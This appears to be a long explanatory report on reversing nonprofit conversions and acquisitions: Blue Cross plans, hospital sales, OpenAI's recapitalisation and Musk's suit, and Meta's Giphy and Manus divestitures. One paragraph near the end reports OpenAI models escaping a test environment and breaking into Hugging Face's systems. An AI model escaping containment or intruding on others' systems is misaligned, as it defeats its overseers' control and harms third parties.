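Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri, the St. Louis plan, used almost the same design a year after California's. It formed a for-profit subsidiary, RightCHOICE Managed Care, transferred its managed-care business to it and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public for roughly $38 million. The state's insurance director approved the reorganization on 14 April 1994, eight days after the formal application.

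According to the application, the nonprofit would keep its traditional insurance business and charitable programmes. But in *Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri v. Angoff* (1998), the Missouri Court of Appeals found that 80 to 90 percent of the nonprofit's health-plan business had gone to RightCHOICE.

| | Blue Cross, 1993 | Blue Cross, 1995 | RightCHOICE, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium revenue | $842 million | $82 million | Not given |
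| Net income | $25.5 million | Loss of $1.4 million | About $23.6 million |

Blue Cross said it had changed its accounting method and that its 1995 premiums would have been $168 million under the old one. That would still have been a fall of 80 percent. RightCHOICE kept all its profits and paid Blue Cross no dividends.

The department began investigating in the summer of 1995, when it learned that Blue Cross had also transferred its policies for people on Medicare, which had produced 76 percent of its underwriting gain in 1993. One document in the application had said that Blue Cross would keep the policies, while another indicated that RightCHOICE would manage them. Officials also discovered that Blue Cross had rewritten its articles of incorporation three times without telling them. It made the first change the day before the approval, and deleted the words "voluntary not for profit" from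 its description of the health plans it ran. Under a later change, its assets would go to its subscribers if it dissolved.

In March 1996 the department offered to settle for about $97 million. Blue Cross broke off the talks in May and sued, asking a judge to declare that it owed nothing. In September the judge ruled for Blue Cross, finding that the reorganisation was lawful and that the department could not withdraw its approval. But in December he ruled for the attorney general, Jay Nixon, who had filed a different kind of claim.

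### Why the approval did not protect the company

Nixon argued that since 1994 Blue Cross had been running a business for profit, which Missouri law did not allow a nonprofit health insurer to do. A state statute let a court dissolve a nonprofit that had "continued to exceed or abuse the authority conferred upon it by law". Nixon did not ask the court to cancel the reorganisation.

This choice let Nixon overcome two obstacles. Blue Cross argued that the state was estopped from suing because the company had relied on the state's approval of its 1994 reorganisation. The appeals court answered that this approval did not conflict with objecting to how the company had operated since. It added that estoppel applies to a government only if officials have committed positive misconduct, which approving an application was not. Another statute protected completed transactions in which outsiders had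 acquired rights. The court said that Nixon could not have used Blue Cross's lack of authority to cancel the sale of RightCHOICE's shares, but that the statute did not cover continuing operations.

Blue Cross replied that the reorganisation was a single act and that Nixon was really challenging that act, whatever he called it. This argument has some merit, since the company was operating in the form that the department had approved. But the department had approved a plan in which the nonprofit would keep serving its purposes, and it had not seen the new articles of incorporation. The court also accepted that a nonprofit insurer may own a for-profit subsidiary if the subsidiary supports its nonprofit work. If RightCHOICE had paid dividends that Blue Cross spent on coverage for poor people, Nixon would have had a much weaker case.

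The company also argued in its defence that it had needed investors' money to survive. The court rejected this on the facts. RightCHOICE had told securities regulators that its business was "not capital intensive", and after the share sale it had $173 million available and no definite plans for it. The judges said the reorganisation would have been illegal even if the company had needed it.

Nixon's approach limited what he could ask for. The public shareholders would keep their shares, and the statute provided for dissolution, a drastic remedy for the largest managed-care provider in the state. The trial judge had to consider alternatives before ordering dissolution, and he put off that question until the appeals were over. No court decided what Blue Cross had to do, but the possibility of dissolution gave the company a strong reason to settle.

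### The Missouri Foundation for Health

The parties announced a tentative settlement in April 1998, before the appeals court ruled in August, and signed it in September. Under the settlement, Blue Cross would become a for-profit company and merge with RightCHOICE, and a new charity, the Missouri Foundation for Health, would receive Blue Cross's 80 percent stake in RightCHOICE.

Carrying out the settlement took more than two years. A special master, whom the trial judge had appointed to examine the deal, objected that the foundation would get the shares but not the other assets Blue Cross still held. The parties responded with the *Amendment to Settlement Agreement* (1999), which added $12.78 million in cash and gave consumer groups a say in choosing the foundation's board. The trial judge still wasn't satisfied that the foundation was getting full value. In December 1999 the Missouri Supreme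 Court ruled that the parties could drop their lawsuits without his consent. Lewis Rice, the law firm that negotiated for the company, says the court held that the judge's approval was "neither required nor permitted".

The settlement also affected the 1998 ruling's value as precedent. Blue Cross had taken the case to the Missouri Supreme Court, and the parties agreed to dismiss it before the court decided it. In Missouri, an appeals court's opinion normally loses its force as precedent once the Supreme Court accepts the case. Lawyers can still use the argument about continuing operations, but judges in Missouri and elsewhere would be free to reject it.

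The foundation received its shares in November 2000, when they were worth about $400 million. Together, the shares and cash it received were worth more than four times what the state had asked for in 1996. A year later WellPoint, which had come out of California's Blue Cross, agreed to buy RightCHOICE for $1.3 billion, and the foundation's value rose to about $880 million. Holding the shares turned out much better than selling them early would have, since the Kansas City plan had offered only $278 million for the St. Louis company during the dispute. But with most of its wealth in one insurer, the foundation could just as easily have lost money.

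In return, the state dropped its claims, and Blue Cross admitted no fault. Under the final agreement, published by Law Insider as the *Amended and Restated Settlement Agreement*, the companies could cancel the deal and demand the return of everything the foundation had received if any future attorney general disputed the state's promises. They evidently wanted a stronger guarantee than the earlier official approval, which had failed to protect them.

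### What other states recovered

Other states also revisited deals they had approved without setting anything aside. The table combines Community Catalyst's record with Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* (2013).

| Insurer | Deal | Settlement | Recovered for charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross of California | 1993 | 1996 | $3.2 billion |
| Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri | 1994 | 2000 | About $413 million |
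| Georgia's plan | 1996 | 1998 | $70–80 million |
| Kentucky's plan | 1993 | 1999 | $45 million |
| Connecticut's plan | 1997 | 1999 | About $41 million |
| Community Mutual, Ohio | 1995 | 1999 | $28 million |

Some of these insurers were much smaller than California's, so the amounts alone do not show which state did best. The kind of deal probably mattered too. In California and Missouri, the nonprofit still held a large block of shares with a market price. In Kentucky, Connecticut and Ohio, the plan had merged into Anthem, an Indiana insurer, and the state had to prove how much of the merged company had once been charitable. Those three plans had also become mutuals, which gave Anthem a reason to deny that they held any charitable assets.

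Two days after Kentucky's attorney general sued Anthem, the company sent a mailing to its policyholders there and took out advertisements warning of higher premiums if he won. The state's insurance commissioner called the campaign "highly misleading" but did not punish the company.

The recovered money did not always go to a similar purpose. Virginia put the $175 million it took from its plan into the state's general fund. Nevada did worst, receiving $1.5 million for a children's health foundation after its plan merged with Colorado's at the end of 1996, two weeks before the public heard about the merger. When the Colorado company later converted, Colorado officials ruled that Nevadans had no right to the proceeds.

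### Compensation or reversal?

These settlements are compensation, since they left the conversions in place. But they came close to reversing the wrong that the states complained of, the loss of charitable property, because nearly all of that property in California and Missouri went back to charity. The California Endowment, the larger of California's two foundations, still has more than $3 billion after three decades of making grants. By about 2008, foundations created by health-plan conversions held $9 billion in 15 states and Washington, D.C., according to Managed Care's *Health Plan Foundations*.

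A foundation can pay for a clinic, but it can't insure people whom other companies have rejected or hold down premiums by accepting a smaller profit. How much the public lost depends on how much of this the nonprofit plans were still doing when they converted. Sylvia Law, a law professor who wrote a book about Blue Cross, told Governing that competition had made it impossible for them to survive "unless they became like the rest of the market".

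Nonprofit insurers had not become entirely like for-profit ones before they converted. The economist Leemore Dafny studied conversions in 11 states and found in 2019 that premiums rose afterwards where the converting plan had a large share of the market. Its competitors raised their premiums too. None of the settlements compensated customers for the increases, and most states negotiated them without knowing that premiums would rise. The California Medical Association had claimed that WellPoint spent only 73 percent of its 1995 revenue on patients, while Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit, spent almost 97 percent. Dafny's study is more reliable evidence, because WellPoint objected that the two companies kept their accounts differently, and the doctors were in a dispute with WellPoint over fees.

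The full-value rule can also prevent a conversion. In 1997 New Jersey's plan wanted to merge with Anthem and denied that it was a charity. A court ruled that it was, and the plan gave up the merger. Managers or buyers who hope to get a nonprofit's assets cheaply have much less reason to convert it if they must pay the full price. The rule won't stop a company that expects to be worth more as a business, as WellPoint was.

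### Conversions refused in advance

Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected a "restructuring" of the state's Blue Cross plan in January 1995. Similar arrangements already existed in California and Missouri at the time. The Maryland plan later joined its counterparts in Washington, D.C., and Delaware under a nonprofit holding company called CareFirst. In January 2002 CareFirst applied to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion.

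By then Maryland's legislature had given the commissioner power to require a payment to charity. In 2002 it also required the applicant to prove that the deal was in the public interest and the buyer to pay the charity in cash. The commissioner hired experts, who told him that CareFirst was worth much more than $1.3 billion. He also learned that its executives would receive $27.4 million for staying on and $47.8 million for the change in control.

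He refused the application in March 2003. In a decision of about 300 pages, he found that the board had failed in its duties, had not obtained a proper price and had not considered how the sale would affect the community. The legislature then replaced some of the directors and wrote CareFirst's charitable mission into law. On the day the governor signed the bill, the national Blue Cross association sued to take away CareFirst's trademark. The eventual settlement let CareFirst keep the name, preserved parts of the law and banned any conversion for five years.

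Premera, which covered more than a million people in Washington State and Alaska, applied to become a for-profit company in 2002. Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, let more than two dozen people and organisations take part in the hearings and refused the application in July 2004. A state appeals court upheld his decision in 2006. In Kansas, the commissioner, Kathleen Sebelius, blocked an insurer's sale to Anthem because she expected it to raise premiums. A judge overruled her, but the state's Supreme Court restored her decision in 2003.

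CareFirst and Premera are still nonprofit and among the largest insurers in their regions. This counts against the usual argument for conversion, that a nonprofit needs investors' money to survive, although two cases are not enough to tell how the companies would have done with that money. Refusing a conversion also took much less time than recovering money afterward. Maryland's commissioner decided in 14 months, while Missouri needed more than six years to get its money.

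Refusing a conversion does not make an insurer charitable, though. In 2014 the insurance commissioner in Washington, D.C., found that CareFirst's company there held far more surplus than it needed, and the two sides argued for years about how much it should spend on the community. States that refused conversions also lack the foundations that conversions could have funded. Whether their residents are better off depends on how each nonprofit behaves, which officials have to keep monitoring.

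### Mission Hospital and HCA

When a nonprofit sells a hospital, patients may have nowhere else nearby to go. Attorneys general therefore often ask the buyer to promise to keep certain services, in addition to checking that it pays full value. Like other conduct remedies, these promises depend on someone enforcing them.

In February 2019, Mission Health, a nonprofit system based in Asheville, North Carolina, sold its hospitals to HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital company in the United States. HCA paid about $1.5 billion, which went to a new foundation, the Dogwood Health Trust. Josh Stein, then the state's attorney general, negotiated conditions before he let the sale proceed. HCA agreed to keep specified services at Mission for ten years, instead of the five it had first offered, and to accept an independent monitor.

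Doctors and nurses left in the following years, and patients complained of long waits. In December 2023 Stein sued HCA for failing to provide the emergency and cancer care it had promised. Soon afterwards federal inspectors found that conditions at the hospital had put patients in immediate danger, though they lifted that finding once the hospital made changes. HCA responded to the lawsuit that it had kept the services open as agreed, and that the contract set no standard of quality. Stein's successor, Jeff Jackson, continued the case after he took office in 2025.

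HCA's argument shows how hard it is to write such a promise. "Emergency care" can describe a department with enough nurses or one where patients wait for hours in a corridor. Stein asked only that HCA keep its promise. If he had tried to cancel the sale, Dogwood would presumably have had to find $1.5 billion, some of which it had already given away, and someone else would have had to run the hospital.

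### Caritas Christi, Steward and St. Elizabeth's

Caritas Christi, a Catholic nonprofit, ran six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts and had heavy debts and pension obligations. In 2010 the private-equity firm Cerberus bought it through a new company, Steward Health Care, in a deal worth about $895 million. Most of the money went towards the debts, the pensions and promised investment in the hospitals, so the sale didn't create a foundation like California's. The attorney general approved it with conditions and monitored Steward for five years.

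The monitoring ended in 2015. The next year Steward sold most of its hospital property to a landlord, Medical Properties Trust, in a deal worth about $1.25 billion. It used the money partly to pay its investors and partly to expand into other states. Its hospitals then had to pay rent on buildings they had owned. Cerberus later gave up its stake at a large profit. Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024.

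By then the attorney general's old conditions no longer helped. Carney Hospital in Boston closed that August. Norwood Hospital had been shut since a flood in 2020 and did not reopen. The state found new operators for the other four, but at St. Elizabeth's it could not agree on terms with the companies that controlled the land and buildings. Governor Maura Healey took the property by eminent domain, the power to seize private property for public use for fair payment. Boston Medical Center, a nonprofit, began running St. Elizabeth's in October 2024.

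The four surviving Caritas hospitals have nonprofit owners again, which makes this the closest of these cases to a full reversal. But it took 14 years and a bankruptcy, and by then two of the original six hospitals were gone. Massachusetts offered $4.5 million for St. Elizabeth's, which the lender behind the property thought was far too little, and promised several hundred million dollars to help the new owners of Steward's hospitals. In California and Missouri the companies had paid for the remedy, but in Massachusetts taxpayers paid for most of it because the investors who had profited were no longer the owners.

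## OpenAI's change of structure and the attempt to undo it

In the 1990s, officials in California and Missouri approved the insurers' for-profit subsidiaries and asked about the charity's property only later. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California set terms before the deal closed. But OpenAI had been turning into a business since 2019, and investors had put billions of dollars into it. Elon Musk, one of its founders, asked a federal court to undo the change, but the court dismissed his claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

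### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. They agreed that it would try to release its technology openly and would not exist "for the private gain of any person". Musk gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the judge who heard his lawsuit (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

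By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the research they planned. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, while the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. That September Musk threatened to stop his funding unless they committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Brockman gave a similar assurance. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a business three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk left the board in February 2018.

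In March 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit would share in the remaining profit only after investors had reached the cap, which was more than $250 billion. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary, which the nonprofit still controlled. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023.

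OpenAI's next plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, persuaded the company to change the plan. Under the new version, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must take into account. The company completed this recapitalisation in October 2025, replacing the capped returns with ordinary shares.

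Microsoft now owns 27 percent of the company, and other investors and employees own 47 percent, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. That leaves the Foundation with about 26 percent of the economic value. It still has full voting control over the board, because it holds a special class of stock, Class N, that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors.

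### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings issued a statement that she did not object to the recapitalisation, and Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI. Their terms are similar, and most are conduct rules. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the main ones:

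- **Control.** The company has the same mission as the nonprofit, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It needs the Foundation's written approval to change that mission, sell material assets or create other shares that can vote on directors.
- **Safety.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
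- **Separate directors.** The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only the Foundation.
- **Reporting.** The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
- **Notice.** The Foundation must tell Bonta's office at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

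Neither side can end the agreement alone, and if OpenAI breaks these promises, California can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A judge would probably order OpenAI to keep its promises, for example by appointing the missing director, but would leave the recapitalisation in place. The attorney general would have a better case for challenging the recapitalisation itself if OpenAI had given his office false or incomplete information. Bonta agreed not to object only on the condition that the information was accurate, and he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". Missouri's attorney general gave up much more in the Blue Cross settlement.

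Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", so she could presumably sue directors who neglected the mission. OpenAI must also give her office advance notice of significant changes in governance.

These powers have limits. California can use the 21 days to investigate and go to court, but it has no veto. The Foundation keeps control only while it holds its Class N stock, which its own board can decide to give up. All of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who are supposed to supervise the company also run it.

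### Was it a good bargain for the charity?

OpenAI's main argument for restructuring is that it needed far more money than donors would give. Its lawyers said at Musk's trial that it could not otherwise have kept up with Google DeepMind. OpenAI also argues that the charity did well from the change. The Foundation is now one of the richest charities in the world, with a stake worth about $200 billion. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

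Whether the Foundation gained financially depends on how much the company eventually returns to investors and the Foundation combined. Suppose the old structure capped investors' returns at exactly $250 billion and gave the nonprofit everything above that. The new structure gives the Foundation 26% of the total, which is more than it would have received under the old one if the total over the company's life is below about $338 billion, and less if it is above. For example, the Foundation would get $65 billion instead of nothing from a total of $250 billion, but $260 billion instead of $750 billion from a total of $1 trillion.

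So the charity gave up most of what it would have received from a very large success in return for a share of a moderate one. That is a strange trade for an organisation whose founders expected its technology to transform the economy. But the old claim was getting weaker, because Microsoft's cap for its 2023 investment started at $60 billion and was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. After ten increases it would have been about $370 billion, more than the whole cap in this example. Investors might also have refused to put in more money under the old terms.

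The critics are more concerned about control. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony at Musk's trial is some evidence against this. He said that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. But he gave few details, so it is hard to tell whether the committee had stopped a release the company strongly wanted.

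### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in August 2024, a year after launching a competing AI company, xAI. His central claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use them for a particular charitable purpose. A gift to a hospital can create such a trust if it is for research on one disease, but not if it is for the hospital's general work. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI said that his gifts had no conditions, and that he had wanted a for-profit company himself as long as he controlled it.

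Musk asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and have OpenAI's gains paid to its charitable arm. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the amount as $150 billion, while *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (The Decoder, 2026) gives up to $134 billion. The payment would have been compensation of the kind that the Blue Cross insurers made. An unwinding would have been much harder to design, because OpenAI had been raising money from investors for six years when it recapitalised. A judge could have tried to restore the capped-profit structure of 2019 or the pure nonprofit of 2015, but the nonprofit had no way to repay Microsoft.

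In December 2024 Musk asked for an injunction to stop the planned conversion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and had said at a hearing that it was a "stretch" to claim irreparable harm to Musk. But she saw "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred", and offered a quick trial that autumn on the central claim. The trial did not start until April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed the recapitalisation.

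In January 2026, before the trial, Musk won an important ruling from Gonzalez Rogers that a donor can enforce a charitable trust under California law, even if the money went through an intermediary fund, as his had. In Missouri, by contrast, a customer of the Blue Cross plan had no right to sue over its assets. Gonzalez Rogers left it to the trial to decide whether Musk's gifts had conditions and when he had learned that OpenAI was breaking them.

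Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial. That left claims against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach. The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

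Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether a trust had existed or whether OpenAI had broken it. The jury also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted unfairly by hiring away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge had planned a second phase to decide remedies, but it never took place.

### When does the clock start?

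Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, starting from when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) explains that his trust claim therefore failed if that period began before 5 August 2021.

This rule works well for a single event, such as a merger, but is harder to apply to an institution that changes in stages, because each stage may look like a small departure from the one before. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how far it had gone. He had not objected to Microsoft's first two investments, but his lawyer called the $10 billion deal in 2023 a "horse of a different color". OpenAI and Microsoft pointed to earlier warnings. Altman had sent Musk the terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019, and Musk had answered neither. In September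 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

The table shows how much depends on the starting date for the trust claim.

| Start of the three years | Deadline | What OpenAI had done by the deadline | Musk's suit of August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019, capped-profit subsidiary | March 2022 | Taken Microsoft's first $3 billion | Too late |
| September 2020, Musk's public comment | September 2023 | Also agreed the $10 billion deal | Too late |
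| January 2023, $10 billion deal | January 2026 | Also completed the recapitalisation | In time |

If the time limit for suing started running in 2019, it expired ten months before the deal that Musk considered the real breach, and more than three years before the recapitalisation. Had he sued in 2019, OpenAI could have credibly replied that the nonprofit was still in control, that investors' profits were capped and that the subsidiary was raising money for the mission. The injunction ruling of March 2025 suggests that an early case would have been difficult. Even with a full conversion planned, Musk could not persuade the judge that he would probably win or that he faced irreparable harm.

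Both sides had awkward arguments to make. OpenAI and Microsoft had to argue that Musk had known about his claim for years and also that the claim had never been valid. Musk had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", but he needed the jury to believe that he discovered the breach much later. The jury's answer was reasonable on this evidence, since a donor who thinks a company has captured his charity has good reason to ask questions. But there was no evidence that Altman had told him the size of the profit cap or told him that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved.

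A court could instead treat each new breach as a new claim with its own deadline, as California's Supreme Court did in 2013 in a dispute over monthly copier charges. Under that approach, Musk could have challenged the 2023 deal but not the 2019 subsidiary. People would also have less reason to sue over every early change in case a worse one follows. But a donor, or a competitor who was once a donor, could wait to sue until the business was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while investors and employees relied on his silence. Separating the stages would also be difficult, because Microsoft's 2023 investment went into a business that already held the nonprofit's staff and technology.

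Attorneys general have more time to sue than Musk did. California's charity law generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable property, so the state could in principle challenge the 2019 transfer until 2029. The agreement with OpenAI also preserves both sides' rights over other transactions. The attorney general can therefore wait for clearer evidence, though the nonprofit's original assets become harder to trace each year.

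### Events since the verdict

Musk announced the next day that he would appeal, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

A serious security incident soon tested the attorneys general's safety terms. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics that includes lawyers from two AI-safety organisations, reports that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI said that the Foundation's safety committee would oversee the investigation. It is not publicly known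 whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

In September the same group checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the two states. It rated 13 as met or presumably met and three as possibly broken, including the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. The rest were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. OpenAI had not yet named the second independent director it had to appoint by late October, and the Foundation seemed to have no staff of its own to supervise the company. The group wants stronger oversight and is not neutral, but it credited OpenAI with much of what the company had done. Its review mentions no enforcement action by either attorney general. Several commitments would be hard for outsiders to enforce or even check, because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its powers.

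OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the safety work that remained, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. By December the company was aiming to list in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest in a larger offer than the company had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

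A stock market listing would require notice to California only if it changed who controls the company or weakened the Class N shares, but it would make a later settlement harder. Unlike the Blue Cross nonprofits in California and Missouri, OpenAI's Foundation no longer owns most of the business. If a court decided that the Foundation should have received more than its 26 percent, the difference would have to come from Microsoft, employees and other investors, who after a listing might include ordinary people through their pension funds.

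## Giphy and Manus: two technology acquisitions that were undone

No court has unwound OpenAI's restructuring, and Meta has so far defeated the FTC's attempt to make it give up Instagram and WhatsApp. But governments have forced Meta to give up two smaller companies. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made it sell Giphy, a library of animated images, in 2023. Chinese officials made it give up Manus in 2026, after it had owned the company for eight months.

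### Giphy

Giphy lets people search for GIFs, the short looping clips that they add to messages. People can also search its library from within Snapchat, TikTok and other apps. Facebook, now Meta, bought Giphy in May 2020. The press reported a price of $400 million, although some later reports gave $315 million.

Companies don't have to report a merger to the CMA in advance, and Facebook closed the deal without seeking its approval. On 9 June the CMA issued a hold-separate order that covered the two businesses worldwide. Facebook asked to be excused from much of the order but declined to supply some of the information the CMA wanted. It challenged the CMA's handling of its request and lost in two courts. In October 2021 the CMA fined Facebook £50.5 million, almost all for failing to report properly on its compliance with the order.

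The CMA ordered a sale the following month, for two reasons. Facebook could have cut off other apps' access to GIFs, or demanded more data about their users in return. Giphy had also begun to sell advertising in the United States, where brands paid to have their GIFs appear in search results, but Facebook closed that business at the time of the merger. The CMA thought Giphy might otherwise have brought it to Britain and competed with Facebook, which had about half of the country's display advertising market.

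In June 2022 the Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected five of Meta's six grounds of appeal, but agreed that the CMA had wrongly withheld information about a similar purchase by Snapchat's owner. The CMA reconsidered the case and reached the same conclusion in October, and Meta said it would accept the decision. Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, agreed in May 2023 to buy Giphy for $53 million, and the sale closed in June.

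Meta therefore got back between 13 and 17 percent of what it had paid. It also agreed to cover some of the cost of keeping Giphy's staff after the sale, so its total loss was larger. Part of the fall in Giphy's price probably had causes other than the order. Technology valuations dropped sharply in 2022, and Meta told the CMA that GIFs had gone out of fashion with young people, though it had an interest in making Giphy look unimportant.

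The original price also included value that only Facebook would pay for, such as better features for Instagram or, if the CMA was right, control over something its competitors needed. Meta had to sell, and Shutterstock was buying a popular library with little revenue. Shutterstock recorded an accounting gain because it valued the business at more than it had paid. The low price is therefore poor evidence that Giphy was worthless, but it does suggest that Giphy was a weaker business than in 2020. The sale restored a GIF supplier that Meta did not own, but Shutterstock would have to rebuild the advertising business.

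### The purchase of Manus and China's order

Xiao Hong, a Chinese entrepreneur, founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, in 2022. In March 2025 it released Manus, an agent that can carry out tasks such as research and coding with little help. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that spring, and the company then moved its headquarters to Singapore, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*.

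Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. The two companies had reached a deal in about ten days, according to people familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025). Meta planned to keep selling the service and to build it into its own products. It also promised that no Chinese investor would keep a stake and that Manus would stop operating in China.

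On 8 January 2026 He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said officials would check whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the press reported that Chinese authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country.

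In a one-line statement on 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required everyone involved to withdraw. The statement did not name Meta or give reasons, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry".

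Meta began separating from Manus within weeks. From the start of June, it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). The investor site Barchart reports that Meta also banned its own employees from using Manus's tools for internal projects and told them to move existing work to Meta's systems.

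On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It scheduled the deletion of some users' data for 23 and 24 August, and gave those users until then to copy it. Manus said it had to do this "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). By 1 September its original founders were running it as a separate company.

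### Who paid, and who owns Manus now

Neither company has published the terms of the separation. A person close to Manus told Caixin's Chinese edition that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and other earlier shareholders had bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion (*Manus Resumes Operating as an Independent Company*, 2026). Tencent is one of China's largest technology companies, and ZhenFund and HSG are Chinese venture capital firms. The founders had earlier been seeking $1 billion towards a buyback (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026).

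Meta may not have received $2 billion back in cash. Meta (2026) reported in its first-quarter accounts that it still owed $2.17 billion for acquisitions at the end of March, up from $159 million a year earlier. It didn't name the acquisitions in that line of the accounts, but if it owed much of the money to Manus's former shareholders, it could have settled part of the buyback by cancelling that debt.

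Nikkei Asia reported that Tencent would become the largest shareholder (summarised in Ifeng Technology, *Tencent to Become Manus's Largest Shareholder*, 2026). People who spoke to the Financial Times in July expected Tencent to hold less than half of the company and said that Benchmark would not take part in the buyback (summarised in Bi, *Tencent Said to Lead Buyback of Manus*, 2026). In October Manus raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with more money from the three earlier investors, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

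If these reports are right, the unwinding made Manus independent again but did not restore its earlier ownership. Benchmark, an American firm, led the last big investment in Manus before the sale, while the company's known investors since the unwinding are mostly Chinese. Manus has not published the size of anyone's stake, including the founders'. It is unclear whether Benchmark had to return any of the money it received from Meta.

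The company's legal home may change too. Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a stock-market listing in Hong Kong, though a person familiar with its plans told reporters that this process would not start before 2027. The people who spoke to the Financial Times expected Manus to keep operating from Singapore. However, a parent company registered in Beijing announced the October funding, according to *Manus Completes New Funding Round* (Ke, 2026).

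The investors seem to have got a good price. Manus's annualised revenue was about $100 million when Meta bought it and had reached $400–500 million by the summer. Bloomberg reported in September that the new funding was expected to value the company at $4 billion. Even if that figure included the new money, the shares Meta gave up for about $2 billion were worth nearly $3.5 billion within weeks. But some of the growth came from Meta's advertising system, and one person quoted by the Financial Times doubted that Manus could sustain it without Meta.

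### Why these reversals happened

| | Giphy | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | May 2020 | December 2025 |
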